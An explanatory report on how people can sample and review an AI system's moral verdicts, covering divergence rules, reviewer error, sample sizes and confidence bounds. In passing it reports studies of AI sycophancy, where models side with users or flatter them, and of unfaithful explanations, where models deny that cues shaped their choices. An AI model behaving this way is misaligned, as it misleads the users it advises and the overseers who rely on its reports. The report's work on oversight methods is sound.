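# Human spot checks of AI moral judgments: sample size, reviewers and what can be detected

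## What is a human spot check of AI moral verdicts?

In a human spot check, people read a sample of an AI system's moral verdicts to draw a conclusion about all of them. Auditors do much the same when they check a few hundred invoices out of a few hundred thousand. A verdict here is any judgment by the system that an act, choice or policy is right, wrong, permissible or better than another.

Suppose an AI system answers a million everyday moral questions a month, such as whether a mother may read her teenage son's messages or whether a man owes his brother an apology. The organisation that runs the system can pay people to read only a thousand of the answers. The difficulty is working out what those thousand show about the 999,000 that nobody will read.

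The figures are invented, but the scale is realistic. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained Delphi, a research system, to predict people's everyday moral judgments (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021), and the public sent it more than four million queries. General chatbots handle far more traffic. Roughly 6% of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, are requests for personal guidance, according to the company's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). Newsday reported that OpenAI places 9% of ChatGPT messages in a category that mixes casual chat, relationship advice and personal reflection. Many of those exchanges contain no moral verdict, but even a small fraction of them would be too many for any team to read.

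### The procedure

The check starts by defining the stream, the full set of verdicts that people want to draw conclusions about. This takes care because a chatbot seldom labels its answers as moral, and advice about lending money to a cousin may contain a verdict in half a sentence. Anthropic began its study with a million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. An automatic classifier then picked out some 38,000 requests for guidance and sorted them into nine domains, including ethics. Any verdict such a classifier misses is excluded from all later steps. People and machines can also disagree about whether an answer takes a side. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared a human audit of 120 deliberately hard cases with two AI judges. Agreement on whether an answer took a side was 88% with one AI judge and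 78% with the other. When the human and the AI judge both read an answer as taking a side, they agreed almost perfectly on which side it took.

The next step is to choose the reference standard, the human judgment with which each verdict will be compared. It could be a panel's majority answer or the spread of the panel's answers. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had three annotators judge each of 500 short moral scenarios, took the majority answer as the standard, and left out items without a usable majority. A verdict counts as a divergence if it departs from the standard under a rule fixed before anyone reads the verdicts. Anyone who writes the rule afterwards can choose one that makes the system look better or worse.

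In the simplest design, every AI verdict has the same chance of being selected, which is why reviewers can generalize from a thousand cases to a million. By contrast, for *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) used a selective sample. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where users describe a personal conflict and the community votes on who was in the wrong, and included only posts where the community had blamed the poster. On average, the 11 AI models tested told the poster that he or she was not at fault in 51% of these cases. This is a large and systematic divergence from the community's votes, but it isn't the share of all verdicts that diverge, because the sample excludes posts where the community sided with the poster. The figure also depends on an AI judge's classification of the models' replies rather than a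 person's.

Reviewers then judge the sampled cases. They may read the AI's verdict and report whether it differs from their own, or give their own answer first and let someone else compare the two. The organisers count the reported differences and estimate the rate across all the AI's verdicts, with a margin of error for chance in the sampling.

The last step is to decide how to respond to the result, which also works best when people set the threshold beforehand. In a 2025 project on how people use Claude, Anthropic had staff label a subset of conversations by hand and revised its definitions and prompts until people and Claude agreed more than 80% of the time. The labels did not concern moral verdicts, but a spot check needs the same kind of pass mark. After a bad result, an organisation might retrain the system, take it off certain topics, or pay for a larger check.

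### The vocabulary, with numbers

The divergence rate, p, is the share of all verdicts that diverge from the reference standard. If p is 2% for the month's million answers, 20,000 verdicts diverge, and a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 20 of them.

A flag is a reviewer's report that a verdict diverges. Reviewers' sensitivity (s) is the probability that they flag a verdict that diverges, and their false-flag rate (f) is the probability that they flag one that does not. With s at 80%, they catch 16 of the 20 divergent verdicts. With f at 5%, they also flag 49 of the 980 that do not diverge. The organisers therefore receive 65 flags, about three-quarters of which are false alarms. If they count every flag as a divergence, they will report a rate of 6.5%, more than three times the true one.

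In this arithmetic, "error" means only that a reviewer's answer differs from the reference standard, such as the answer most members of a larger panel would have given. A reviewer who misses a divergence has not necessarily made a moral mistake, because she may be right and the panel wrong.

Power is the probability that a check detects a divergence rate of a given size if it exists. Suppose the rate p falls to one in a thousand, which still means 1,000 divergent verdicts a month, and the reviewers make no mistakes and raise the alarm at a single divergence. A random sample of 1,000 verdicts then has about a 63% chance of containing at least one divergence, so the power is 63%. More than a third of the time, the check finds nothing although the problem is real. (A short formula gives the sample size needed for a chosen power.) Rates this low matter in practice. Anthropic studied 1.5 million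 Claude conversations and found potential for severe "disempowerment" in roughly one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, depending on the domain. Anthropic uses the term to mean that an AI's influence grows until a user's own judgment is fundamentally compromised.

An overall rate can also hide a much higher rate in one slice of the stream, meaning a recognisable kind of case, such as one topic or one type of person affected. In Anthropic's guidance study, Claude was sycophantic (too ready to agree with users or praise them) in 9% of guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. In the thousand cases of the example, a topic that makes up 1% of the stream supplies only about ten.

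### Why people want such a check

An organisation can check an AI's answers to arithmetic or chess problems against known solutions, but ethics has no agreed list of answers. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers evaluate moral reasoning in AI, descriptive ethics (the study of what people believe) has established datasets and measuring tools, but normative ethics (the study of what people ought to do) does not. Each team therefore builds its own collection of norms, which makes the results hard to compare. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar go further and argue that moral ground truth is generally unattainable except in extreme cases, because reasonable people can disagree on most complex moral problems.

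A less expensive substitute for human reviewers is to have an AI grade the verdicts. Anthropic's guidance study largely did this for privacy reasons. A Claude model graded Claude's conversations, and people verified a small subset of the grades. This method may be good enough for tracking a known fault from one model version to the next, but it provides weak evidence that the verdicts are acceptable. A system with a skewed view of, say, what employees owe an employer will probably grade according to the same view. An AI's prediction that wiser and better-informed people would approve adds little, because the prediction comes from the system being tested.

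A second model, even one from a rival company, is a weaker check on an AI's moral verdicts than a second person, because models tend to agree with one another more than people do. Machidon and colleagues found that three leading models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed with one another on 91% of final answers, compared with 88% for human annotators. The gap was much wider when they picked the moral principles at stake in everyday scenarios. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap was 0.69 between the models' choices and 0.42 between the annotators' choices. This closer agreement does not prove that the models share errors.

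User satisfaction is not a reliable check either, because the person who asked the question is badly placed to judge the answer. Cheng and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, who read responses from or talked to either a flattering AI or a more candid one about an interpersonal conflict. Participants rated the flattering responses about 9% higher in quality and trusted that model more, although it left them more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship.

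### Agreement and correctness

A spot check measures how often an AI's verdicts agree with those of a particular set of people. If all the verdicts in a sample of a thousand matched the reference standard, that would be strong evidence of agreement across the full stream of verdicts, but it would not prove that the verdicts are right.

In *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, LaCroix and Luccioni (2022) use the example of the Moral Machine experiment, an online game that asked people around the world whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Its data describe what people say they would choose. Concluding that a car ought to choose the same way means deriving an "ought" from an "is", and a good score would show only that the car's choices match the average opinion of the players. They add that any test of ethical correctness assumes that moral facts exist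 and that people have access to them. Moral realists accept that such facts exist, but others deny it, some because they think moral claims express attitudes rather than state anything true or false, and some because they think all moral claims are false.

This is a serious objection to a test that scores a machine on how ethical it is. It is much weaker against a spot check whose organisers report agreement and identify the people the machine agrees with. LaCroix and Luccioni recommend something close to this when they urge researchers to talk about values and to ask whose values they are. The organisers also don't have to decide whether moral facts exist. The panel may be wrong about such facts if they do exist, and people may still want to know whether a machine that advises millions has drifted away from what they think even if they don't.

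Delphi shows how easily agreement with people gets confused with moral correctness. Jiang and colleagues reported that it predicted the "correct" judgment 92.8% of the time, where correct meant matching crowd judgments. The test used unseen items from the same collection of 1.7 million judgments that supplied its training data. The researchers called the system descriptive, but the reply *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objected that a system which tells users something is wrong is prescribing. It also argued that average human judgment is a poor substitute for a system of ethics, which has to stay open to debate. The 92.8% doesn't measure how often Delphi diverged from human judgment on the four million queries the public typed in.

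When people and an AI disagree, the people can be wrong too. *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025), a study of how well language models detect moral content in text, re-examined selected posts in which the AI had found far more moral content than the human annotators had. An independent expert sided with the AI on most of them. This evidence is limited because it comes from one expert and hand-picked posts, and whether a text contains moral content is easier to settle than whether an act is wrong. Still, a disagreement is better treated as a reason to look at the case again than as a finding that the AI was wrong.

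Even full agreement on verdicts does not show what reasons a model relied on. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Discerning What Matters* that a system that perfectly predicted how people answer sums would reproduce their common errors, and that alone would not make it good at mathematics. Machidon and colleagues found that the top models matched the human majority on 88 to 89% of items but cited a different mix of moral grounds. A model that reaches the same verdicts as people for different reasons may disagree with them when the cases change. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham (UAB), a 2026 paper in *Nature* similarly argues that current tests do not prove moral competence, and calls for evaluations that reveal how and why a model responds as it does.

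### Has anyone run one?

A human spot check combines existing methods from audit statistics and moral psychology. The sampling and the concept of statistical power come from audit statistics, while the panels and the ways of asking people for a moral judgment come from moral psychology. The problem it addresses comes from AI oversight, and is part of a wider effort to help people supervise more AI work than they can read.

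No published study appears to have combined a random sample from a live stream of moral verdicts, a human reference standard, and a sample size chosen in advance to detect a stated divergence rate. A search could easily miss one, since Snoswell and colleagues estimate that the literature doubles about every 14 months. Companies may also run such checks without publishing them. But the survey by Snoswell and colleagues makes the gap plausible. In searches up to July 2025, it found 69 papers that evaluated the moral competence of language models. Of these, 52 compared the models with some reference standard, but only 14 used cases from real-world sources, and 66 relied on fixed sets of test cases.

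Kilov and colleagues came closest statistically. They recruited 590 assessors to compare moral reasoning from seven sources, six AI models and one group of people. They calculated beforehand that 2,016 paired comparisons would give them 85.6% power to detect a moderate gap between the best and worst sources. The assessors judged the quality of reasoning on 12 vignettes, so the study ranks the sources but doesn't give a divergence rate. On those vignettes, taken from published work, every model did as well as the human group or better. In a second experiment, new scenarios buried the morally relevant facts among irrelevant ones, and several models were significantly worse than people at identifying the relevant facts. Real questions are cluttered in the same way, which is a good reason to draw the thousand cases from the stream itself and not from a tidy test set.

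## What counts as a divergence from human views?

Reviewers need a rule that defines divergence before they can count divergences. At least four rules are plausible, and the same AI can pass one and fail another on the same case.

Suppose a mother promised her fifteen-year-old son that she would not read his messages. His marks have collapsed, he will not say why, and she reads them. Suppose also that in a panel of 100 people, 60 say she did wrong and 40 say it was permissible.

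### Four rules for one dilemma

Under a majority rule, an AI's verdict diverges if it contradicts the answer that most of the panel gave. For example, if most of the panel answered "wrong", a verdict of "permissible" diverges. The rule is easy to apply and gives a yes or no for each verdict. But it treats a 60–40 split the same as a 99–1 split, so an AI that sides with 40 people out of 100 gets the same mark as one that sides with only one.

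Under a more lenient acceptance rule, a verdict diverges only if, say, fewer than 20% of the panel accept it. Both answers about the mother pass. The organisers must define "accept", because a reviewer may find a verdict defensible without sharing it. The rule can also be extended to answers that set out several views. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of ways to make AI reflect diverse values, distinguishes coverage (the share of people's supported views that the answer includes) from validity (the share of the answer's views that people support). If people support three views of the mother's conduct, and the AI offers one of them plus another that nobody supports, coverage is one-third and validity is one-half.

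Under a spread rule, the organisers ask the AI the same question many times and compare the split in its answers with the split in the panel's. If 60% of the panel answers "wrong" and the AI does so every time, the gap is 0.40. The rule needs a tolerance, such as 0.15, and it passes or fails a whole case rather than a single verdict.

| The AI's answers to 100 repeats of the question | Majority rule | Acceptance rule (at least 20%) | Spread rule (gap of at most 0.15) |
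|---|---|---|---|
| "Wrong" every time | No divergence | No divergence | Diverges (gap 0.40) |
| "Permissible" every time | Every verdict diverges | No divergence | Diverges (gap 0.60) |
| "Wrong" 60 times, "permissible" 40 times | 40% of verdicts diverge | No divergence | No divergence (gap 0) |

When a panel splits 60–40, an AI that gives each answer as often as the panel does will disagree with the majority 40% of the time. An AI that always sides with the majority avoids this, but its answers don't match the spread of the panel's views.

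When the verdicts match, a reasons rule counts a divergence if the reasons differ. Suppose most of the 60 people who blame the mother cite her broken promise, while the AI cites the boy's privacy. Both blame her, but the AI would probably also blame a mother who had promised nothing, and the panel might not.

### How far apart are people and AI systems?

Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, compared the spread of human and model judgments on real dilemmas. They collected posts from late 2024 on the Reddit forum where users ask who was in the wrong. Because models may have memorised the forum's answers in training, the researchers had an AI rewrite each post in neutral terms and discarded any that it could still trace to the forum. That left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgments, an average of 32 each. They then asked each model about each dilemma as many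 times as people had judged it.

Their measure is the absolute difference between two shares:

gap = |share of people who answer "acceptable" − share of the model's answers that are "acceptable"|

The best single models, from OpenAI, had an average gap of about 0.25, and pooling the answers of all the models only reduced it to 0.22. Models matched people well where more than 90% of people agreed. Where people split almost evenly, the gap for OpenAI's models rose to about 0.34, because the models often settled on one answer, usually "acceptable". Chance alone would produce some gap, but 0.34 is well above the roughly 0.10 by which two groups of 32 people from the same evenly divided public would differ on average.

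The test included GPT-4o mini, o1, o3-mini, Claude 3 and 3.5, and Llama 3, all released between early 2024 and early 2025. These models are now several generations old, so the exact figures may not hold for current systems.

The pattern appeared again in somewhat newer models. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4, on 2,262 everyday requests for advice. For each request, ten people chose between two courses of action. The scenarios concern traits such as empathy and impulsiveness more than right and wrong, but the researchers applied both a majority rule and a spread comparison to the same models.

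When at least eight in ten people agreed, some of the most capable models disagreed with them in 15 to 20% of cases. For instance, nine in ten people would tell a frightened manager to hide that fear from a team facing layoffs, but Claude Sonnet 4 recommended admitting it. When people split evenly, a model gave the same answer more than 90% of the time on average, and models from different companies agreed with one another at least 83% of the time. So a model can side with the majority even though its answers vary far less than people's do. However, the researchers told the models to commit to one course of action, so the test could not show whether a model would otherwise have said that people disagree.

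People and models can also differ in how they weigh one consideration against another. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked models from 2024 and 2025 which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, and compared their answers with earlier human studies. In one set of comparisons, 289 people tended to put the patients' age ahead of their drinking habits, while many models did the reverse. People also made exceptions and might pass over a younger patient who drank heavily and had had cancer, whereas two DeepSeek models chose the younger patient every time.

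In clear cases, where people were nearly unanimous, the models agreed with them. A spot check made up mostly of clear cases would therefore show a low divergence rate and miss a consistent difference in priorities.

The models also stayed undecided much less often than people did. When the researchers offered a coin flip as a third option, people used it in most scenarios and the models hardly ever did. Rewording the option, for example as a request for more information, made little difference for most models. Training four open models on 3,960 human decisions made them choose the coin flip more often, but in over 60% of those cases the person had made a choice. A check that offers reviewers only "wrong" and "permissible" cannot detect this difference, because it forces undecided people to choose too.

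A narrow spread may not be a fault. One thoughtful person asked the same question 32 times would also give much the same answer, so comparing one model with a crowd may seem unfair. Dickerson and colleagues reply that the comparison suits a system that many people consult, because any leaning it has reaches all of them. That is a good reason to measure the spread, but not to make an AI copy the human one, which would mean telling 60 of 100 mothers in the same position that they did wrong and the other 40 that they did not.

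Copying the spread of human answers is also fairly easy. Russo and colleagues cut the average gap from 0.22 to 0.08 by prompting models with sets of values sampled from people's own explanations, which changes the mix of answers without improving any single answer. Taubenfeld and colleagues treat their spread comparison as a diagnostic and leave open what an AI should do when people disagree, which seems right for spot checks too. A large gap is a warning that the AI may be pushing everyone the same way, but it doesn't mean that any particular verdict is bad.

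### Same verdict, different reasons

In the test by Machidon and colleagues, leading models matched the human majority 88 to 89% of the time, and the annotators agreed with one another 88% of the time. These figures measure different things. If three people answer a two-option question and any two of them agree 88% of the time, each person matches the majority about 94% of the time, partly because their own vote counts toward it. The models therefore came close to the annotators but did not clearly equal them.

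People's and models' reasons overlapped much less. For part of the test, both picked from a list of moral principles such as harm, honesty and promise-keeping. The researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of principles both picked by the number either picked. If one picks harm and honesty and the other picks harm and respect, the overlap is one in three, or 0.33.

The overlap between models and annotators was 0.35 for everyday wrongdoing and 0.24 for cases about excuses. But the annotators' overlap with one another was only 0.42 and 0.27, respectively. Much of the mismatch is therefore ordinary disagreement among people, and a rule that counted every mismatch as a divergence would also count the annotators as diverging from one another.

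The more telling difference is in the reasons each group favours. In one item, someone says they need not pay cash at a toll booth because they stole the car. All three annotators and all the models rejected the excuse, but two annotators classed it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model classed it as morally wrong. Across the excuse cases, annotators chose "irrelevant" most often (38%), and the leading models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time. Models also cited promise-keeping much less than annotators did.

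Russo and colleagues also found that models drew on a narrower set of values. The ten most common values made up 81.6% of the values in the models' explanations and 35.2% of those in people's. Nine of the ten were the same for both, so the models cited familiar values, but fewer of them. Some of this difference is probably an artefact, because the prompt asked for a concise explanation and one model answering 32 times will tend to give more repetitive answers than 32 different people.

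A check that compares only verdicts records all of these cases as agreement, but that agreement may not last when the details change. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, compared 22 models with 132 people on dilemmas in a plain version and in versions that stressed the consequences, the suffering or a close relationship. People's answers changed most when the person affected was close to them, while most models' answers changed most when the text spelled out the consequences. A model that agreed with people on the plain versions did not necessarily shift as they did. The human survey was small, with 20 scenarios, but the study is direct evidence that agreement on one set of cases may not carry over to another.

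An AI's explanation can be sensible and still misdescribe how the model reached its answer, so having reviewers read the explanations is not a complete remedy. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) calls an explanation faithful only if it identifies all the factors that caused the answer and correctly describes how they relate.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) give an example of an unfaithful explanation in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and making it swerve into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. A reviewer who saw only the first answer would have credited the model with a principle it did not follow.

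*Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) added short cues to moral choices, such as a remark that the user would prefer to save one group. The cues shifted the models' choices by 12 to 18 percentage points on average, sometimes in the opposite direction from the cue. In 78% of the reversals that the researchers followed up on, the models identified the cue but denied that it had affected them.

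Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, found that 13 models appealed to abstract principles in 86% of their responses, almost regardless of the dilemma, and that some models made choices that did not fit those arguments. An AI classified the responses using a contested theory of moral development, so the exact percentage deserves less weight than the mismatch between arguments and choices.

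Still, explanations can help predict what a model will do. Mayne and colleagues had other AI systems predict a model's behavior in a similar case, with and without its explanation. With the explanation, they made 11 to 37% fewer errors. Only about 6 to 9% of the explanations from recent leading models were so misleading that every predictor got the similar case wrong. Most of these tests concerned matters such as medical diagnosis and income, and one of the seven datasets covered moral dilemmas.

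A model that leaves out a reason has not necessarily overlooked it. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, used dilemmas for which philosophers had listed the points a good analysis should cover. Three leading models scored 68 to 72% against those lists when they answered freely. When the models wrote such lists themselves, they included 84 to 89% of the philosophers' points and added many of their own. The AI judge that scored them may have been generous, since it gave even a very small model 81%. Still, the increase shows that the reasons a model gives depend a lot on how it is asked.

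In a spot check, a difference between the AI's reasons and the panel's is most useful for deciding what to test next. If reviewers notice that an AI never mentions the mother's promise, they can remove the promise from the story, ask again, and see whether the AI's verdict changes in the same way as the panel's.

### Is matching verdicts the wrong target?

Snoswell and colleagues regard moral ground truth as mostly out of reach, so they think evaluators should stop aiming for matching verdicts. They add that no method of combining people's conflicting answers into one standard is neutral. Different methods give different results, and the combined view can contradict itself.

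Three reviewers of the mother's case are enough to produce contradictory majorities. Ana thinks the promise was binding and the boy's trouble did not excuse breaking it, so the mother did wrong. Ben thinks the promise was binding but the trouble excused her. Carla thinks the promise had lapsed, but that the trouble would not have excused breaking it. The majority view is therefore that the promise was binding, that there was no excuse for breaking it, and that the mother did nothing wrong. An AI that matched the majority on all three questions would contradict itself.

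Snoswell and colleagues prefer to ask whether an AI is reasonable. On their account, a reasonable agent reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, justifies them adequately, treats similar cases alike, and makes only reasonable mistakes. Only 10 of the 69 papers they surveyed tested whether verdicts fell within an acceptable range. Kilov and colleagues took a related approach, scoring separate skills that included picking out the morally relevant facts and noticing when more information is needed. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) adds the worry that a model may imitate moral reasoning without any stable commitments behind it, which it calls the "facsimile problem" and credits to Haas and colleagues.

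Like the objection about deriving an "ought" from an "is", these arguments are stronger against treating agreement as proof of moral competence than against checking the answers a deployed system gives people. Users act on a model's verdicts, and a model that reasons well in tests could still start giving the answer that they owe their elderly parents nothing. Someone would have to read the answers it gives real users to notice the change.

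A spot check can do much of what Snoswell and colleagues propose. An acceptance rule roughly tests whether verdicts stay within an acceptable range, and asking again with small changes tests whether the AI treats similar cases alike. The acceptance rule is only a rough test because it counts how many reviewers accept a verdict. If a quarter of the panel shares a prejudice, a verdict reflecting that prejudice passes, while a sound but unpopular verdict may fail. Deciding who is right then requires an argument about the case itself.

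### What to settle before sampling

The organisers have to choose the main rule before drawing cases, partly because it determines how many people must judge each case. An acceptance rule seems the most defensible choice for everyday moral advice, but it needs more than a handful of reviewers. If 20% of the public accepts a verdict, a panel of three has a 51% chance of including nobody who accepts it, and a panel of ten has an 11% chance. The result also depends on who sits on the panel and whether they would give the same answers next month.

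Cases on which people disagree need a separate policy. Taubenfeld and colleagues applied their majority rule only where at least 80% of people agreed. Sauter and Schirmer instead put dilemmas in a separate "ambiguous" class when 40 to 60% of people favoured breaking the moral rule at stake.

Including contested cases can raise the divergence rate several times over. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 sampled cases are contested, and that the AI contradicts the majority in 120 of those and in 20 of the other 700. The divergence rate is 14% with the contested cases and about 3% without them. Leaving them out would be a mistake, since people are probably most likely to seek advice when the answer is unclear. It is better to report the two groups separately, with a majority rule for the clear cases and an acceptance rule for the contested ones.

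The definition must also specify how much weight severity gets. A yes-or-no rule ignores differences of degree, which can be systematic. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, had models rate 116 short scenes from 0 ("not at all wrong") to 4 ("extremely wrong") and compared the results with ratings from a representative US sample. On average, the models were more lenient than people about disloyalty, disobedience and acts that people find degrading, and harsher about cruelty, unfairness and restrictions on freedom. If people rate an act of disloyalty at 3 and an AI rates it at 1, both have called it wrong, so the difference doesn't count as a divergence under a yes-or-no rule. The models dated from 2025 or earlier and the human ratings came from a single survey, so the direction of the differences may not hold for newer systems or other populations.

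Divergences also differ in how much harm they could do. An AI that is too forgiving about a forgotten birthday does less damage than one that excuses hitting a child. Organisers could give serious cases more weight, but the total then becomes unstable. If 19 divergences about manners each have a weight of 1 and one about violence has a weight of 20, the single case supplies more than half of the score, and a different random sample might have missed it. A simple rate with a separate count of severe divergences is easier to interpret. The organisers should define "severe" in advance and decide whether one such case is enough to act on.

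## How many cases must be checked if reviewers never err?

Once the organisers have defined a divergence, the number of cases they must check depends mainly on how rare a problem they want to catch. The calculation is simplest if we assume that reviewers flag every divergent verdict and nothing else. Real reviewers make mistakes, which increases the number needed, so the result is a minimum.

### The chance of finding at least one

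Suppose a share p of all verdicts diverge and the organisers draw one verdict at random. The chance that it does not diverge is 1 − p. The chance that two random verdicts both pass is (1 − p)², and for n verdicts it is (1 − p)^n. In every other outcome the sample contains at least one divergence, so

chance of at least one divergence = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If reviewers are perfect and one divergence is enough to raise the alarm, this is the power of the check. Solving for n gives the sample size for any chosen power:

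n = ln(1 − power) / ln(1 − p)

For 95% power and a rate of 1%, that is −2.996 divided by −0.01005, or 298.07, which rounds up to 299 cases.

| True divergence rate | Cases for 80% power | Cases for 95% power | Cases for 99% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 161 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 1,609 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 16,094 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Raising the chance of finding at least one divergence from 80% to 95% less than doubles the number of cases needed, but a divergence rate ten times lower requires about ten times as many. An organisation that checks a thousand cases a month will almost certainly find at least one divergence in a month if the rate is 1%, but has only about a 10% chance of doing so if the rate is 0.01%.

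If the true rate of divergences is 0.1%, a sample of 300 cases has only a 26% chance of containing one. Finding none in 300 cases is therefore weak evidence that the true rate is below 0.1%.

In *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), researchers made a tool fail at random, at rates they set, to study how AI models respond to rare faults. At the three lowest rates, from 0.1% down to 0.01%, they ran 90 batches of 50 trials and recorded no failures. The formula predicts nearly that result, because even at 0.1%, a batch of 50 has no failures 95% of the time.

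Public safety tests have the same weakness. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied the formula to eight sets of test prompts, the largest of which had 2,100. A model that gives harmful answers 0.1% of the time would get a perfect score on AdvBench, a widely cited set of 520 prompts, in 59% of attempts. If the rate were 1%, it would get a perfect score in only 0.5% of attempts. A perfect score can therefore be good evidence that a model has no common faults, but it is nearly worthless for ruling out rare ones.

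### What a clean sample shows

After a clean sample, the useful figure is the highest divergence rate that is still plausible. By convention, this is the rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a sample of n verdicts contains no divergence, the 95% upper bound on the divergence rate is close to 3/n for samples of more than about 30. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 1,000 verdicts, the bound is about 0.3%, so as many as 3,000 of the month's million answers could still diverge.

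The rule is well known in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from an injured blood vessel. Depending on the series, the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100. They warned surgeons against calling a technique safe based on one small series.

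The exact, or Clopper–Pearson, bound also covers samples in which reviewers find divergences. It is the highest divergence rate at which a sample would still have a 5% chance of containing no more divergences than the reviewers found. In a sample of 1,000, the bound is 0.30% if they find no divergences, 0.47% if they find one, 0.63% if they find two and 0.77% if they find three.

The standard formulas that most software offers estimate uncertainty from the variation within the sample, so they do not work when the sample has no divergences and therefore no variation. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) points out that two common methods, the ordinary bootstrap and the Student interval, then give a range from zero to zero, which would imply certainty that nothing is wrong.

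Published bounds also depend on whether they are one-sided or two-sided. A standard 95% interval is two-sided and leaves a 2.5% chance of error at each end. With no divergences, the lower limit is zero and the true rate cannot fall below it, so the upper limit carries 97.5% confidence, as GraphPad's *The meaning of "95% confidence" when the numerator is zero* explains. For 91 cases with no divergences, the one-sided 95% bound is 3.2%, but the upper limit of a standard 95% interval is 4.0%.

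In the human check of 120 hard cases from *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, the author and the AI judges recorded which of two courses of action a model's free-text answer chose. The author and one judge, Claude Opus, both saw a clear choice in 91 cases, and they never recorded opposite choices. He and a second judge, from the GPT family, recorded opposite choices once in what must have been about 83 cases where both saw a clear choice, which would raise the bound to 5.6%.

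These bounds only illustrate the arithmetic, because the author picked hard cases instead of drawing them at random. The audit also tested whether an AI judge can tell which course of action an answer recommends, and a judge could do that perfectly even if every recommendation were one that most people reject.

Very small human checks are common in AI research. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), a person checked ten cases for each AI judge, and two of the judges agreed with the person on every case that could be decided. Ten cases with no disagreements would give a bound of 26% even if they had been drawn at random, and the paper says the check was meant to catch badly miscalibrated judges, not to provide a tight bound. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) used a stronger check. A human coder read 252 items, a random 20%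 of those the AI judges had coded, so the disagreements in that sample can be used to estimate how many there are in the rest.

The 95% describes how often the method works. If the true rate were 0.3% or more, a sample of 1,000 would contain no bad answers at most about 5% of the time. This is not the probability that the rate is below 0.3%, which also depends on what people had reason to believe beforehand. Some statisticians think those beliefs should go into the calculation. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that cautious upper bounds can lead to poor decisions later, and that it is better to be candid than conservative. For example, a team that uses the 0.3% bound to hire staff for 3,000 bad answers a month is planning for something close to the worst case.

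If a system passes a check of 1,000 cases and had already passed five earlier checks of the same size, ignoring the earlier results would discard useful evidence, since 6,000 cases with no errors give an upper bound of 0.05% on the error rate. But old results can be a poor guide if the model version or the questions people ask have changed. Two teams with different prior beliefs would also report different figures from the same 1,000 cases. For a published result, a bound calculated from the current cases alone is easier to check.

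The bound applies only to the stream that supplied the cases. In an extreme example from Kaur, a model could fail on a kind of request that is almost absent from the test set but makes up nearly all of real use, and a clean test would provide no evidence about that failure. Similarly, a thousand clean answers from April give no guarantee about a model released in May. A low overall bound also doesn't rule out a high divergence rate in one small slice of the stream.

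### Detecting, measuring and deciding

The numbers in the table are for learning whether divergences occur at all. Measuring how common they are takes more cases. For a rough 95% margin of error on either side of the estimate, the usual planning formula is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / margin²

The organisers have to guess p, perhaps from a pilot. If they expect about 2% and want to be within one percentage point, they need 753 cases. To be within half a point they need about 3,000, because halving the margin quadruples the sample. Measuring a rate of 0.1% to within half its size takes about 15,400 cases, five times as many as detecting it, because a 95% chance of seeing at least one divergence requires a sample large enough to contain three on average, while this precision requires about 15.

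Often the organisers don't need a precise rate. They need to decide whether to keep the system running, and for that they have to name two rates, one they can live with and one they cannot. Factories have long used such plans to accept or reject shipments. According to NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, a handbook page from the US standards agency, a plan consists of a sample size n and a number c, and the shipment passes if the sample contains no more than c defects. The chance of passing is

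P(pass) = Σ (from d = 0 to c) of [n! / (d!(n − d)!)] × p^d × (1 − p)^(n − d)

The designer chooses n and c so that this chance is high at the tolerable rate and low at the intolerable one. No simple formula gives n and c, but a computer can find them by trying values.

Suppose a divergence rate of 0.2% is tolerable and 1% is not. The organisers could check 1,000 cases and pass the system if no more than four verdicts diverge. At the tolerable rate, they would expect two divergences and would wrongly fail the system about 5% of the time. At the intolerable rate, they would expect ten and would wrongly pass it 2.9% of the time. Alternatively, they could check 299 cases and pass the system only if no verdicts diverge.

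| True divergence rate | Passes if 299 cases contain no divergence | Passes if 1,000 cases contain at most four |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 99.6% |
| 0.2% | 55% | 95% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 44% |
| 1% | 5% | 3% |
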